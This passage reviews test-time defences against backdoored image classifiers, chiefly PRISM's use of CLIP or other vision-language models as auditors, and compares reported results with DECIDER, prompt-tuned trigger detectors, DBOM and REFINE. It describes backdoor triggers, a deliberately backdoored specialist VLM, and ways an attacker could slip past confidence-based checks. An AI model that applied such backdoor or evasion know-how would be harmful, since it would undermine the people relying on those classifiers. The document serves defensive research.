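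| Way to fit the auditor | What the defender needs | How the backdoor could reach the auditor | Tested on backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare how the classifier and a general model group images | The classifier's internal features, reference images, a labelled validation set | Through the classifier's confidence or triggered reference images | No |
| Train a companion classifier | The classifier's early layers and labelled training set | Through those layers and labels | No |
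| Train prompts to recognise triggers | Images with known triggers | No direct way | Yes |
| Build prototypes from verified images | A few correctly labelled images per class | No direct way | Not in the PRISM experiments |
| Use a specialist VLM | A VLM for the field, usually from a third party | Through a backdoor in the VLM itself | Yes, on one dataset |

### Comparing how two models group the same images

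In some specialised fields, the text anchors are misplaced even though the image encoder still separates the classes. *Great Models Think Alike* (Deng, Xiong and Hooi, 2023) avoids text by checking whether the protected classifier and a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as CLIP) place each new image near the same reference images.

The two models' embeddings can differ in length and orientation, so comparing them directly makes no sense. The method compares rankings instead. It sorts $n$ reference images by their similarity to the new image, once in the classifier's embedding space and once in the foundation model's. The $k$ nearest images in the classifier's space count as relevant, and the agreement score is high if the foundation model also ranks them near the top:

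$$A = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(\Pi'_i)\,/\log(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(\Pi_i)\,/\log(i+1)}$$

Here $\Pi_i$ is the $i$-th image in the classifier's ranking, $\Pi'_i$ is the $i$-th in the foundation model's, and $r$ is 1 for a relevant image and 0 otherwise. With several foundation models, the method averages their scores.

In an invented example with $k = 3$, the three images nearest a clean frog image in the classifier's space are 1st, 4th and 1,000th in CLIP's ranking, which makes $A$ about 0.72. If a trigger moves the frog image next to three airplane images that CLIP ranks 5,000th, 8,000th and 20,000th, $A$ falls to about 0.11.

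The reference images come from the classifier's training set, and the agreement score doesn't use their labels. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 2,000 of them were enough to beat the baselines, and results levelled off at around 10,000 to 20,000. Labels become necessary in the next step, which uses a validation set to learn how far disagreement should lower the classifier's confidence. The method divides the classifier's raw class scores by a temperature

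$$\tau(x) = t + t_s\,A(x)$$

where $t$ and $t_s$ are the learned numbers. The predicted label stays the same.

Deng and colleagues measured how well the adjusted confidence separates correct predictions from mistakes. The figures below are for a ResNet-50 classifier and give the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one:

| Test images | Classifier's confidence alone | With CLIP | With CLIP and a second model |
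|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 with added corruptions | 77.8% | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Bird species | 86.0% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet classes as sketches | 79.4% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The gain is large on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but there is none on sketches. On ImageNet, temperature scaling without the agreement score reached 86.35%, and adding the score raised that by only 0.03 points.

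A foundation model was more useful for catching mistakes when nearest-neighbour classification on its image embeddings worked well for the dataset. The domain gap still matters, but only the part that comes from the image encoder. The method is therefore promising for fields where the encoder does well, such as overhead photographs of aircraft.

Deng and colleagues also found that models pretrained on the same data tend to give similar agreement scores, whatever their architecture. They recommend combining models with different pretraining data. The same advice should apply to choosing an auditor, since many classifiers start from a public pretrained model that may share the auditor's pretraining data. In one of their ImageNet tests, the classifier was a fine-tuned CLIP and the foundation model was a larger CLIP.

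None of the classifiers in their main experiments had a backdoor. Their theory does give some reason to expect that the method would notice one. For an image that the foundation model gets right, they prove for a simplified regression problem that the classifier's error $e$ satisfies

$$e \le (C + \lVert w_0 \rVert)\,d + C$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two embeddings after the best possible rotation, $w_0$ holds the weights of the classifier's last layer, and $C$ bounds the mismatch between the two models' last layers. Rearranging gives $d \ge (e - C)/(C + \lVert w_0 \rVert)$, so a large enough error forces the embeddings apart. But the link to the agreement score runs only one way. They prove that the score is high when the two spaces have nearly the same local geometry, and not that it is low when the embeddings are far apart.

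An attacker can also exploit the final score because it still depends on the classifier's confidence. Suppose the temperature is 1 at full agreement and 3 at no agreement. A clean image whose label leads every other class by 8 points keeps that lead, while a triggered image's lead of 25 is divided by 3 to give 8.3, so the triggered image still gets the higher confidence. Averaging scores failed in the PRISM tests for much the same reason. A defender worried about backdoors would do better to threshold the agreement score alone.

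Triggered images in the reference set could also spoil the comparison. If the trigger is a picture laid over the whole image, CLIP may group the triggered images together as the classifier does, and the two models would then appear to agree.

### Training a companion for the classifier

*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) trains a second classifier that relies on features a person would consider relevant. It first prompts GPT-3, a language model, for short phrases describing how each class looks, such as "thin whiskers" for a cat. CLIP's text encoder turns the phrases into embeddings.

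The companion takes the output of the protected classifier's first block of layers and passes it through its own version of the remaining layers to produce an embedding in CLIP's space. Each class's score is the average or highest similarity between this embedding and the class's phrases. The companion is trained on the classifier's labelled training images, some of which are blended or distorted to make it more robust. Without these alterations, detection quality on CIFAR-100 dropped by about half.

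Disagreement between the two models is the cross-entropy of their probabilities,

$$D(x) = -\sum_c p_c(x)\,\log q_c(x)$$

where $p_c$ comes from the classifier and $q_c$ from the companion. If the classifier gives "airplane" 99% and the companion gives it 90%, $D$ is about 0.1. If the companion gives it only 2%, $D$ is about 3.9. The threshold is the value at which the share of accepted validation images matches the classifier's accuracy on them.

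The tests used datasets in which classifiers make predictable mistakes. In Waterbirds, for example, the training images link water birds with water backgrounds, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. The table compares the better of DECIDER's two versions on each dataset with the best score computed from the classifier's own output. Matthews correlation combines both kinds of error into one number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

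| Dataset | Method | Mistakes caught | Correct labels accepted | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Classifier's own output | 48.8% | 80.2% | 0.28 |
| Waterbirds | DECIDER | 60.6% | 85.8% | 0.46 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | Classifier's own output | 42.9% | 96.2% | 0.37 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | DECIDER | 54.4% | 97.0% | 0.49 |
| Cats and dogs, with few cats in training | Classifier's own output | 43.0% | 92.0% | 0.34 |
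| Cats and dogs, with few cats in training | DECIDER | 57.8% | 95.5% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifier's own output | 68.9% | 81.1% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | DECIDER | 79.3% | 74.7% | 0.53 |

The companion doesn't need to be more accurate than the classifier. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, both were right about 31% to 32% of the time, yet DECIDER caught 85% of the mistakes, compared with 81% for the best baseline. But DECIDER's fixed threshold can fail badly when the images change. With both models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, one version caught 97% of the mistakes but accepted only 13% of the correct labels. PRISM's use of running statistics is meant to avoid this kind of failure.

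DECIDER does not test backdoors, and Subramanyam and colleagues leave adversarial attacks to future work. The design looks poorly suited to backdoors. If the training set contains frogs with a patch and the label "airplane", the companion learns the same false rule as the classifier. Training makes this worse by doubling the weight of any image that the classifier gets right and the companion gets wrong. The backdoored classifier answers "airplane" for a poisoned frog, which matches the label, so a companion that correctly answers "frog" receives the double penalty.

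A verified clean training set would remove most of this problem, but a defender who had one could train a new classifier instead. Even with clean data, the shared early layers would remain a possible weakness. Detection got worse when the companion took its input from later layers of the classifier. Subramanyam and colleagues attribute this to early layers carrying less bias. In this case, more independence from the classifier also improved detection.

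They also tried zero-shot CLIP as the companion, which is close to how PRISM starts. Its Matthews correlation was −0.01 with class names and 0.02 with the descriptive phrases, compared with 0.46 for the trained companion. They don't name the dataset, but 0.46 matches Waterbirds. They attribute CLIP's poor result to its features differing too much from the classifier's for disagreement to be informative. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since PRISM gets useful results from such disagreement.

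A more likely explanation is that CLIP was bad at this task. With two classes, a companion that is right half the time disagrees as often with correct labels as with wrong ones. The names "water bird" and "land bird" may also lead CLIP to rely on the background, which is the same mistake the classifier makes. Either way, the result is evidence against assuming that a clean general VLM will catch ordinary errors without adaptation.

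### Training prompts to recognise triggers

A defender could also teach the VLM what triggers look like and ignore the classifier completely. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, do this by prompt tuning, which trains a few inputs to the text encoder while both encoders stay frozen. They put three trainable vectors of 512 numbers each in front of the words "clean" and "backdoored", so training adjusts only 1,536 numbers. A new image gets the description whose embedding is more similar to its own.

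They used six triggers: two from BadNets (a square and a pixel pattern), two "Trojan" triggers (a square and a watermark), and two nearly invisible patterns. In each run, the prompts learned from clean images and from images with five of the triggers. The test set contained every clean test image and a copy of each with the sixth trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Trigger left out of training | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB traffic signs |
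|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| Trojan square | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| First invisible pattern ($l_2$-inv) | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| Second invisible pattern ($l_0$-inv) | 96.5% | 87.0% |
| BadNets square | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| BadNets pixels | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Average | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The 86% average includes a near failure on pixel triggers. Stein and colleagues suggest that such small changes barely alter the embedding. The other five triggers were only partly unfamiliar, because each closely resembled at least one trigger in the training set. For example, when they left out the Trojan square, they still trained the prompts on the Trojan watermark and the BadNets square. A harder test would leave out a whole family of similar triggers.

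Accuracy on a balanced test also overstates how useful the alarms would be in practice. Suppose 1% of arriving images are triggered and the detector classifies 96% of each kind correctly. In 10,000 images, it would flag 96 of the 100 triggered ones and 396 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

The learned prompts also depend on the field. When they were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on traffic signs, or the reverse, accuracy fell to between 71% and 82% for the five easier triggers and stayed near 63% for pixels. Without any training, putting "a photo of" before the two words gave 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CLIP evidently can barely recognise triggers by default, and PRISM relies on this.

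This kind of detector is fully independent of the protected classifier and needs no class names. But because it doesn't use the classifier's label, it can't determine whether the trigger worked. It will probably also miss clean-image attacks, because their trigger can be an ordinary feature of the photograph. PRISM checks the label, so it is stronger in both cases, but it needs class names and isn't fully independent of the classifier.

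Xu and colleagues call PRISM the first use of a VLM for data-free backdoor defence that requires neither a change to training nor access to the model's weights. Two years earlier, Stein and colleagues had proposed placing a prompt-tuned detector in front of a deployed classifier to block triggered images, which also requires neither. Xu and colleagues don't cite this work. The earlier detector isn't data-free, because it must be trained on labelled triggered images. It was also tested in 2024 without a protected classifier behind it, so attack success rate wasn't measured. PRISM may still be the first data-free system of its kind, but it wasn't the first proposal to use a VLM as a gatekeeper against triggers at test time.

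The successor, DBOM, identifies the trigger and the object together. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) pairs every class with the same six triggers and a "no trigger" option, which gives 301 pairs for traffic signs and 70 for CIFAR-10. DBOM learns separate representations of triggers and objects from some of these pairs. On pairs it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 95.5% for traffic signs and 97.3% for CIFAR-10.

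"Unseen" has a weaker meaning here than in the 2024 tests, because the system has already learned every trigger and only the kind of object it appears on is new. A defender must keep a library of known triggers and fine-tune part of the system when a new one appears. Stein and colleagues also designed DBOM mainly to clean a dataset before training, and it is too late to do that for a finished classifier that someone has downloaded.

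DBOM's reported false-alarm rate is uncertain. In a test with 5% of the traffic-sign images poisoned, it found 98.5% of the poisoned images, and 98.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 99.9%, but the reported accuracy is 98.4%. If the lower accuracy is right and refers to the same clean-or-poisoned decision, only about 76% of the flagged images were poisoned.

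### Adapting the auditor with a few verified images

A defender who can get a few correctly labelled images per class could use them to build visual prototypes before deployment, a simple form of few-shot adaptation. Unlike PRISM's prototypes, which probably depend on the classifier's labels, these would get their specialised knowledge from the people who checked the images. The auditor would therefore fit the field better without losing any independence from the classifier.

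It may not take many images. Suppose the true average of a class's embeddings has length $\rho$, which is below 1 because the embeddings point in different directions. The similarity between that average and a prototype built from $n$ random images of the class is roughly

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)/n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, this gives 0.80 for one image, 0.95 for five and 0.98 for sixteen. The calculation assumes the images are a fair sample. If sixteen tissue images all came from one slide, the prototype would represent that slide more than the disease.

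Setting the threshold takes more data than building the prototypes. To reject about 2.3% of correct labels, the gate's threshold must be near the 2.3rd percentile of their scores, and sixteen images of a class contain on average less than one score that low. Pooling sixteen images from each of the 43 traffic-sign classes would give about sixteen such scores, but only for a single threshold shared by all classes. The defender could instead set each class's threshold from PRISM's running statistics and use the verified images only for the prototypes.

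The labels need to be correct, but an occasional image with a trigger does little harm. If a person gives an image of a frog with a coloured patch the label "frog", the image correctly goes into the frog prototype. Triggers would cause trouble only if many images in one class carried them, because that class's prototype would then attract triggered images.

PRISM's ablation has no version with such prototypes, so it can't show how much accuracy the online ones lose by relying on the classifier.

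### Using a specialist that may itself have a backdoor

Training a specialist VLM already supplies the knowledge that few-shot adaptation tries to add. QuiltNet, for example, was trained on one million pairs of tissue images and text. But a defender who uses such a model has to trust whoever trained it. Xu and colleagues tested a bad case on the LC25000 tissue images by giving QuiltNet a backdoor with the same trigger and target class as the protected classifier's.

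Their solution is a chain of two audits. CLIP, which they assume to be clean, first checks QuiltNet's labels the way PRISM normally checks a classifier's. The corrected QuiltNet then audits the protected classifier.

| Arrangement | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Protected classifier, no defence | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| CLIP alone | 53.7% | 0.6% |
| Backdoored QuiltNet alone | 75.2% | 98.1% |
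| CLIP checks the classifier | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Backdoored QuiltNet checks the classifier | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| CLIP checks QuiltNet | 79.2% | 3.2% |
| CLIP checks QuiltNet, which then checks the classifier | 95.8% | 4.5% |

QuiltNet alone audits clean images well but cannot stop this attack, because it supports the same forced label as the classifier. CLIP blocks the attack but causes many mistakes on clean images. The chain keeps most of QuiltNet's accuracy on clean images and most of CLIP's protection against the attack. Per 1,000 clean images, the classifier alone makes 13 mistakes, the system with CLIP as direct auditor makes 121, and the chain makes 42.

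The chain can work because CLIP's mistakes do less damage when CLIP can replace only QuiltNet's labels. When CLIP audits the classifier directly, one poor score is enough to replace a correct diagnosis. In the chain, CLIP may wrongly replace QuiltNet's label on a clean image, but the protected classifier's label is lost only if the second gate also rejects it. The second gate tolerates some disagreement, and its auditor is right 79.2% of the time instead of 53.7%. On a triggered image, CLIP finds little support for the target class and replaces QuiltNet's forced label, so QuiltNet's output no longer supports the classifier's label.

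The second gate needs the auditor's scores for every class, but Xu and colleagues don't explain which scores it uses after CLIP has rejected QuiltNet's label. CLIP's own scores are the natural choice. If the gate uses them, the final check on triggered images depends almost entirely on CLIP, and the chain adds specialist knowledge only when CLIP accepts QuiltNet's label.

All of the security therefore still comes from CLIP. An attack that also worked on CLIP would pass both steps, no matter how many specialist models were placed between CLIP and the classifier. The advantage for the defender is that only one model has to be trustworthy, and it can be a widely used general one.

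The choice of target class may have made the test easier. LC25000 has five classes, and CLIP mislabels 46.3% of the clean images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong classes, CLIP would assign the target class to about 12% of images from other classes. It assigned that class to only 0.6% of the triggered images, which suggests that it rarely mislabels other tissue as this class. A target that CLIP often assigns by mistake would be harder to reject. Repeating the experiment with each of the other four classes as the target would show how much the result depends on this choice.

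The evidence comes from one dataset and one coordinated attack. Xu and colleagues also recommend the chain for tasks such as 3D perception and industrial monitoring, where public VLMs may have too little domain knowledge. CLIP would have to provide the first check there too, and the LC25000 result doesn't show that it could.

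## How well does the gate work on ordinary and on specialised images?

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM against eleven backdoor attacks on classifiers. BadNets adds the same visible patch to each poisoned image, and Blend adds the same faint overlay. WaNet warps the image slightly, BPP reduces the number of colour levels, and IAB and SSBA give every image its own trigger. LC, SIG and CTRL are clean-label attacks. FLIP and GCB are clean-image attacks, and the PRISM researchers designed GCB themselves. By default, the attacker poisons 5% of the training images, or 50% in clean-label attacks, presumably of the target class alone.

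PRISM's researchers tested it against all eleven attacks on five datasets, and against Blend, BPP and CTRL on 17. They usually used CLIP as the auditor, but also tried SigLIP and ImageBind, which compare embeddings as CLIP does, and the generative models Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 10% with each of the six. Switching the protected classifier to any of three other architectures also made little difference on CIFAR-10. All these figures are the researchers' own, and although their code is public, nobody else seems to have published a test of PRISM yet.

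### What counts as a catch or a false rejection

Two further rates describe the gate itself. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered images that it rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it rejects. Xu and colleagues narrow both. Their TPR covers only triggered images that fooled the protected classifier, and their FPR covers only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly:

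$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Pr(\Delta \le \tau \mid \text{forced label}), \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \Pr(\Delta \le \tau \mid \text{correct label})$$

This is a reasonable choice, since a gate that rejects a wrong label on a clean image has done its job. These are the averages over the eleven attacks:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy of CLIP alone | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 43.6% | 88.7% | 3.7% |
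| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.7% | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 25.1% | 96.3% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 62.3% | 99.1% | 10.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57.8% | 98.0% | 13.8% |

The low TPR on MNIST is almost certainly a misprint. For CTRL, the table gives a TPR of 10.0% and an ASR of zero. These can't both be right if the attack worked at all, because the attacker succeeds whenever a forced label passes the gate. If the TPR for CTRL were 100%, the average TPR on MNIST would be 96.9%.

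False rejections rise with the number of classes, not with CLIP's errors. Five datasets is a small sample, but the pattern fits what Ming and colleagues found for longer class lists. A long list also leaves fewer images for setting each class's threshold.

The final output can still be correct when the gate rejects a correct label. Under GCB on CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 88.6% of clean images correctly, and the gate rejected 19.6% of those correct labels. If every such rejection had produced a wrong label, the system's accuracy could not have exceeded 82.6%, even if it had corrected all the classifier's errors. Its accuracy was 90.1%, so the auditor must often have returned the label that the gate had just rejected, as happens when the threshold is above 1.

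Under FLIP on the traffic signs, clean accuracy falls by 3.4 points, but the FPR is only 0.4%. Accuracy can fall only when the gate rejects a correct label, so an FPR this low can't explain the drop, and the two figures probably come from different runs.

### What the gate adds to CLIP on everyday images

The rival defences all rely on the protected classifier's own output. LPP and C&C repair the classifier, as CLP does. TeCo checks whether its prediction survives changes to the image, as SCALE-UP does, and BDMAE cleans the image with a generative model, as ZIP does. *REFINE* (2025) trains a module that transforms the image before it reaches the classifier, and adds an output mapping that reassigns the class labels. The table gives averages over the eleven attacks, with 5% of the training images poisoned for CIFAR-10 (apart from the clean-label attacks) and a poison rate of 1% for GTSRB:

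| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 79.0% |
| CLIP alone | 86.7% | 0.4% | 25.1% | 0.1% |
| Averaged scores | 94.7% | 75.7% | 91.2% | 28.8% |
| PRISM | 93.2% | 0.8% | 93.4% | 3.6% |
| REFINE | 86.9% | 14.3% | 97.7% | 11.0% |
| LPP | 89.3% | 28.8% | 95.7% | 20.4% |
| TeCo | 86.3% | 29.5% | 95.2% | 47.8% |
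| CLP | 90.1% | 34.6% | 93.5% | 26.3% |
| SCALE-UP | 83.7% | 37.5% | 97.3% | 46.8% |
| ZIP | 82.4% | 40.6% | 96.2% | 25.2% |
| BDMAE | 90.2% | 42.8% | 96.8% | 35.8% |
| C&C | 87.7% | 55.3% | 81.8% | 28.2% |

On CIFAR-10, CLIP alone would already stop the attacks. The gated system is 6.5 points more accurate than CLIP alone and perhaps 0.4 points less secure. It is also slightly more accurate than the undefended classifier, because CLIP corrects some of the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

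The claim of an ASR below 1% seems to rest on small samples. PRISM's eleven attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are 0, 1.1, 2.2 or 4.4%, all multiples of 1/90. This suggests that each was measured on about 90 triggered images, for example 100 images less ten real airplanes. An attack that never succeeds in 90 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 3%. Pooled over all the attacks, the results would be eight successes in 990 attempts, which is compatible with a true average from about 0.3% to 1.6%. That is still far below every rival, but PRISM's 0.8% and CLIP's 0.4% would be too close to tell apart with samples of this size.

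On CIFAR-10, the share of poisoned training images had little effect on the average ASR, which was 0.7% with 1% poisoned, 0.8% with 5% and 1.1% with 10%. The averages on the traffic signs were also steady, at 3.6%, 3.5% and 4.0%, but one attack, WaNet, became much more effective as the share rose. Its ASR was 0.8% with 1% poisoned, 9.2% with 5% and 12.0% with 10%.

### Traffic signs, and the comparison with REFINE

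On the traffic signs, CLIP alone is 25.1% accurate and the gated system is 93.4% accurate. This is the stronger demonstration of the method, because CLIP is unusable there by itself. But the gate also more than tripled the share of clean signs mislabelled, from 2.0% with the undefended classifiers to 6.6%, a drawback that doesn't appear in the CIFAR-10 results. Seven of the eight rival defences had higher clean accuracy than PRISM on the signs. Xu and colleagues write that model repair often reduces accuracy significantly on this dataset, which is true of C&C but hardly of LPP.

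REFINE is the strongest of the rivals. *REFINE* starts from the idea that a defence works better when the transformation moves the image's internal features far from where they were. The attack-by-attack results on GTSRB show where this works:

| Attack | Undefended ASR | REFINE clean accuracy | REFINE ASR | PRISM clean accuracy | PRISM ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.4% | 97.9% | 0.1% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
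| Blend | 93.4% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| WaNet | 70.7% | 97.4% | 1.3% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| BPP | 75.3% | 97.7% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| IAB | 67.3% | 98.4% | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| SSBA | 95.8% | 98.3% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 7.6% |
| CTRL | 79.5% | 98.3% | 0.2% | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| SIG | 78.2% | 98.1% | 0.5% | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| LC | 80.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 93.0% | 9.9% |
| FLIP | 38.8% | 94.6% | 25.1% | 92.2% | 4.8% |
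| GCB | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 6.7% |

REFINE's average ASR of 11.0% comes almost entirely from the two clean-image attacks. Over the other nine, it has a mean ASR of about 0.3% and a clean accuracy of 98.1%, compared with 3.1% and 93.7% for PRISM. Most of PRISM's rates on the traffic signs look like multiples of 1/119, which suggests small samples, but the gap in ASR is still too wide to be chance.

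The triggers in clean-image attacks can be ordinary image content. A transformation that leaves the signs recognisable to the classifier probably leaves some of that content recognisable too, which would explain the failure on these attacks. PRISM's auditor never learned the link between the content and the forced label, so the content gives it no basis for supporting that label.

CIFAR-10 reverses the order. Without the clean-image attacks, PRISM has a mean ASR of 0.4% and REFINE 3.0%, and PRISM is about seven points more accurate on clean images. Part of REFINE's deficit is a single collapse to 60.9% accuracy under SSBA. So the general VLM has the advantage on everyday photographs, and on traffic signs the answer depends on which attacks the defender fears. PRISM's worst ASR there is 9.9% and REFINE's is 93.0%, which favours PRISM for someone who has no idea how the classifier was trained.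 Someone who can rule out clean-image attacks would do better with REFINE, provided that images are available to train its transformation module. (The PRISM comparison classes it as data-free, although training that module must require images of some kind.)

The choice of target class probably didn't make PRISM's results look better than they should. Xu and colleagues repeated nine of the traffic-sign attacks with five different target classes, and the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0.4% to 3.1%. It was highest for the 20 km/h limit, the target in the main tests.

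### How an auditor that misreads most images can still catch triggers

An auditor that gets three signs in four wrong can still be a useful check, because the gate does not depend on accuracy. Accuracy is the share of genuine images whose own class scores highest, which means a margin above zero. The gate sets its threshold for each label from the usual margin for that label, so it can catch triggered images if they receive less support for the target class than genuine members of that class do.

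In an invented example, a classifier answers "20 km/h" for five genuine 20 signs and for five other signs with a trigger. Both auditors below give the triggered images margins of −0.16, −0.14, −0.13, −0.12 and −0.10. They differ only in how they score the genuine signs. The threshold is two standard deviations below the mean of the genuine margins, without the skewness correction:

| | Margins of the genuine 20 signs | Genuine signs read correctly | Threshold | Triggered images rejected |
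|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | −0.07, −0.05, −0.04, −0.02, +0.01 | 1 of 5 | −0.09 | 5 of 5 |
| Auditor B | −0.15, −0.09, −0.04, +0.01, +0.10 | 2 of 5 | −0.20 | 0 of 5 |

Auditors A and B both have an average margin of −0.034. Auditor A misclassifies nearly every sign, but by a similar small amount each time, so the triggered images stand out. Auditor B classifies twice as many signs correctly but detects no triggered images, because its scores vary so much that a margin of −0.16 looks normal.

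Auditor A can also fail if the forced label is close to the truth. It might recognise a speed limit sign but be unable to read the number. A 50 sign with a forced "20" label would then receive a margin of about −0.04, just like a real 20 sign, and no threshold could separate the two. A weak auditor therefore protects best when it can detect the difference between the forced label and the truth.

Xu and colleagues make a similar argument, describing the auditor in domains where it is weak as a loose constraint that intercepts statistical outliers and otherwise leaves the classifier's decision in place. Their best evidence comes from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, where CLIP alone was right 13.4% of the time. With CLIP as the auditor, the gated system held the success rates of the three attacks to between 0.8% and 1.8% and lost less than two points of clean accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL read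 64.5% of the same digits correctly but did worse as the auditor, with attack success rates of 3.6% to 8.0% and a loss of about 4.6 points. Zero-shot accuracy was evidently a poor guide to which model would make the better gatekeeper.

After the first images, the auditor that guarded SVHN used visual prototypes fitted to house numbers as well as text anchors. Its success in catching the triggers therefore can't be credited to the text anchors alone, which had an accuracy of 13.4%. The prototypes were probably fitted with help from the classifier's own labels. Nobody has reported how accurate this adapted auditor was, though it would be easy to measure and would show how inaccurate an auditor can be while the gate still works.

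### False rejections when attacks are rare

TPR and FPR say nothing about how common attacks are, and in most deployments they would be very rare. If one image in 10,000 carries a working trigger and the classifier labels all the others correctly, the average rates for GTSRB give

$$9{,}999 \times 0.068 \approx 680 \ \text{false rejections}, \qquad 1 \times 0.963 \approx 0.96 \ \text{triggers caught}$$

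That is about 680 false rejections for each triggered image that arrives, or roughly 700 for each one the gate catches. A person who spent ten seconds checking each rejected image would work for about two hours per triggered image. Half of all rejections would be real attacks only if about 6.6% of images carried triggers. If one in 10,000 did, the FPR would have to be about 0.01% to reach the same share.

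PRISM replaces rejected labels automatically, so the more relevant cost is wrong labels. The drop in accuracy from 98.0% to 93.4% means about 460 additional mislabelled signs in 10,000. In return, the gate lowers the chance that the one triggered image gets the attacker's label from 79.0% to 3.6%. The exchange is worthwhile only if one forced label does as much harm as about 610 ordinary errors:

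$$\frac{460}{0.790 - 0.036} \approx 610$$

A defender may well accept that ratio when an error could open a door lock for the wrong face or cause a stop sign to be read as a speed limit, but it makes no sense for sorting holiday photographs. REFINE's average figures give a ratio of about 44 because it lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the average hides the fact that REFINE gives almost no protection against GCB.

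A triggered image is easier to find among the rejections for a single class. The 20 km/h limit makes up about 0.54% of the signs, so 10,000 images contain about 54 of them, and at the average rate the gate would wrongly reject about four. The one triggered image would then be among five rejected images instead of 681. A defender doesn't know the target class in advance but could watch for a label whose rejection rate climbs, because a backdoor with one target class gives that label to every image it causes the classifier to misclassify. PRISM already keeps separate statistics for each class, so counting rejections too would take almost no extra work. A single rejection would still be poor evidence of an attack, but a build-up of rejections in one class would be somewhat better evidence.

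### Accuracy gains that come from poor classifiers

Averaged over the 17 datasets, PRISM with CLIP increased clean accuracy by 7.2 points under Blend, 8.2 under BPP and 6.8 under CTRL, with an average ASR of 1.3% to 1.5%. Most of the accuracy gain comes from datasets on which the protected classifier was already worse than CLIP.

Some repair of the figures is necessary before making the comparison. One table reports a gain of 6.4 points on MNIST for a classifier that was already 99.5% accurate, which is impossible. The other table of the same results has shifted rows, but matching them to datasets by the classifier's accuracy gives a loss of 0.3 points on MNIST and of 1.2 on ImageNet, where the first table has a gain of 5.8. With those two corrections, the changes under Blend are as follows:

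| Datasets | Number | Average change in clean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier more accurate than CLIP | 7 | −1.6 points | −5.6 to +2.2 |
| CLIP more accurate than the classifier | 10 | +12.0 points | +1.9 to +33.4 |

The classifiers in the second group were often very poor. The flower classifier was right 31.0% of the time, and the texture classifier 25.7%. The first group represents the case PRISM is meant for, in which the classifier has information the VLM lacks, and the typical result there is a small loss.

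On photographs of cat and dog breeds, the gate raised accuracy by only two to five points, even though CLIP was right 87.3% of the time and the classifier only 26.6%. One likely reason is that the thresholds depend on the classifier's labels. When nearly three-quarters of those labels are wrong, CLIP's support for them is usually weak, so a wrong label no longer looks like an outlier. On STL-10, where the classifier was right about two-thirds of the time, the wrong labels stood out and the system ended up slightly more accurate than CLIP. But this can't be the full explanation, because the texture classifier was as inaccurate as the pet classifier and the gate still brought it almost to CLIP's level.

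### Speed, and using CLIP before training instead

The gate runs a second model on every image. With CLIP as the auditor, PRISM takes 12.5 milliseconds per image on an A100, or 80 images a second when they arrive one at a time. It ranked between second and fourth fastest of the nine defences, depending on the measurement. An A100 could keep up with a video camera that records 30 frames a second, but a car or a factory camera is unlikely to contain that GPU. Methods such as CLP have an advantage here because they repair the classifier once and need no further checks.

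A defender who still controls the training could use the VLM once, to remove poisoned images before they create a backdoor. The five PRISM researchers had built such a system earlier. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP and a measure of uncertainty to separate a poisoned training set into suspicious and trustworthy parts. The measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

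$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one class. In classifiers that are still in training, triggered images have unusually low entropy, because the trigger is such an easy pattern to learn. This also helps against clean-label attacks, whose poisoned images have no wrong label to detect.

Xu and colleagues compared this system (CGD) with PRISM and eight other training-time defences on CIFAR-10. CGD had an average ASR of 0.2% and PRISM 0.8%, and both had a clean accuracy of 93.2%. The other eight had average ASRs of 20.3% to 46.1%. Most of them stopped some attacks completely but missed others. DBD, for instance, reduced the ASR to zero against IAB but left it at 100% against Blend.

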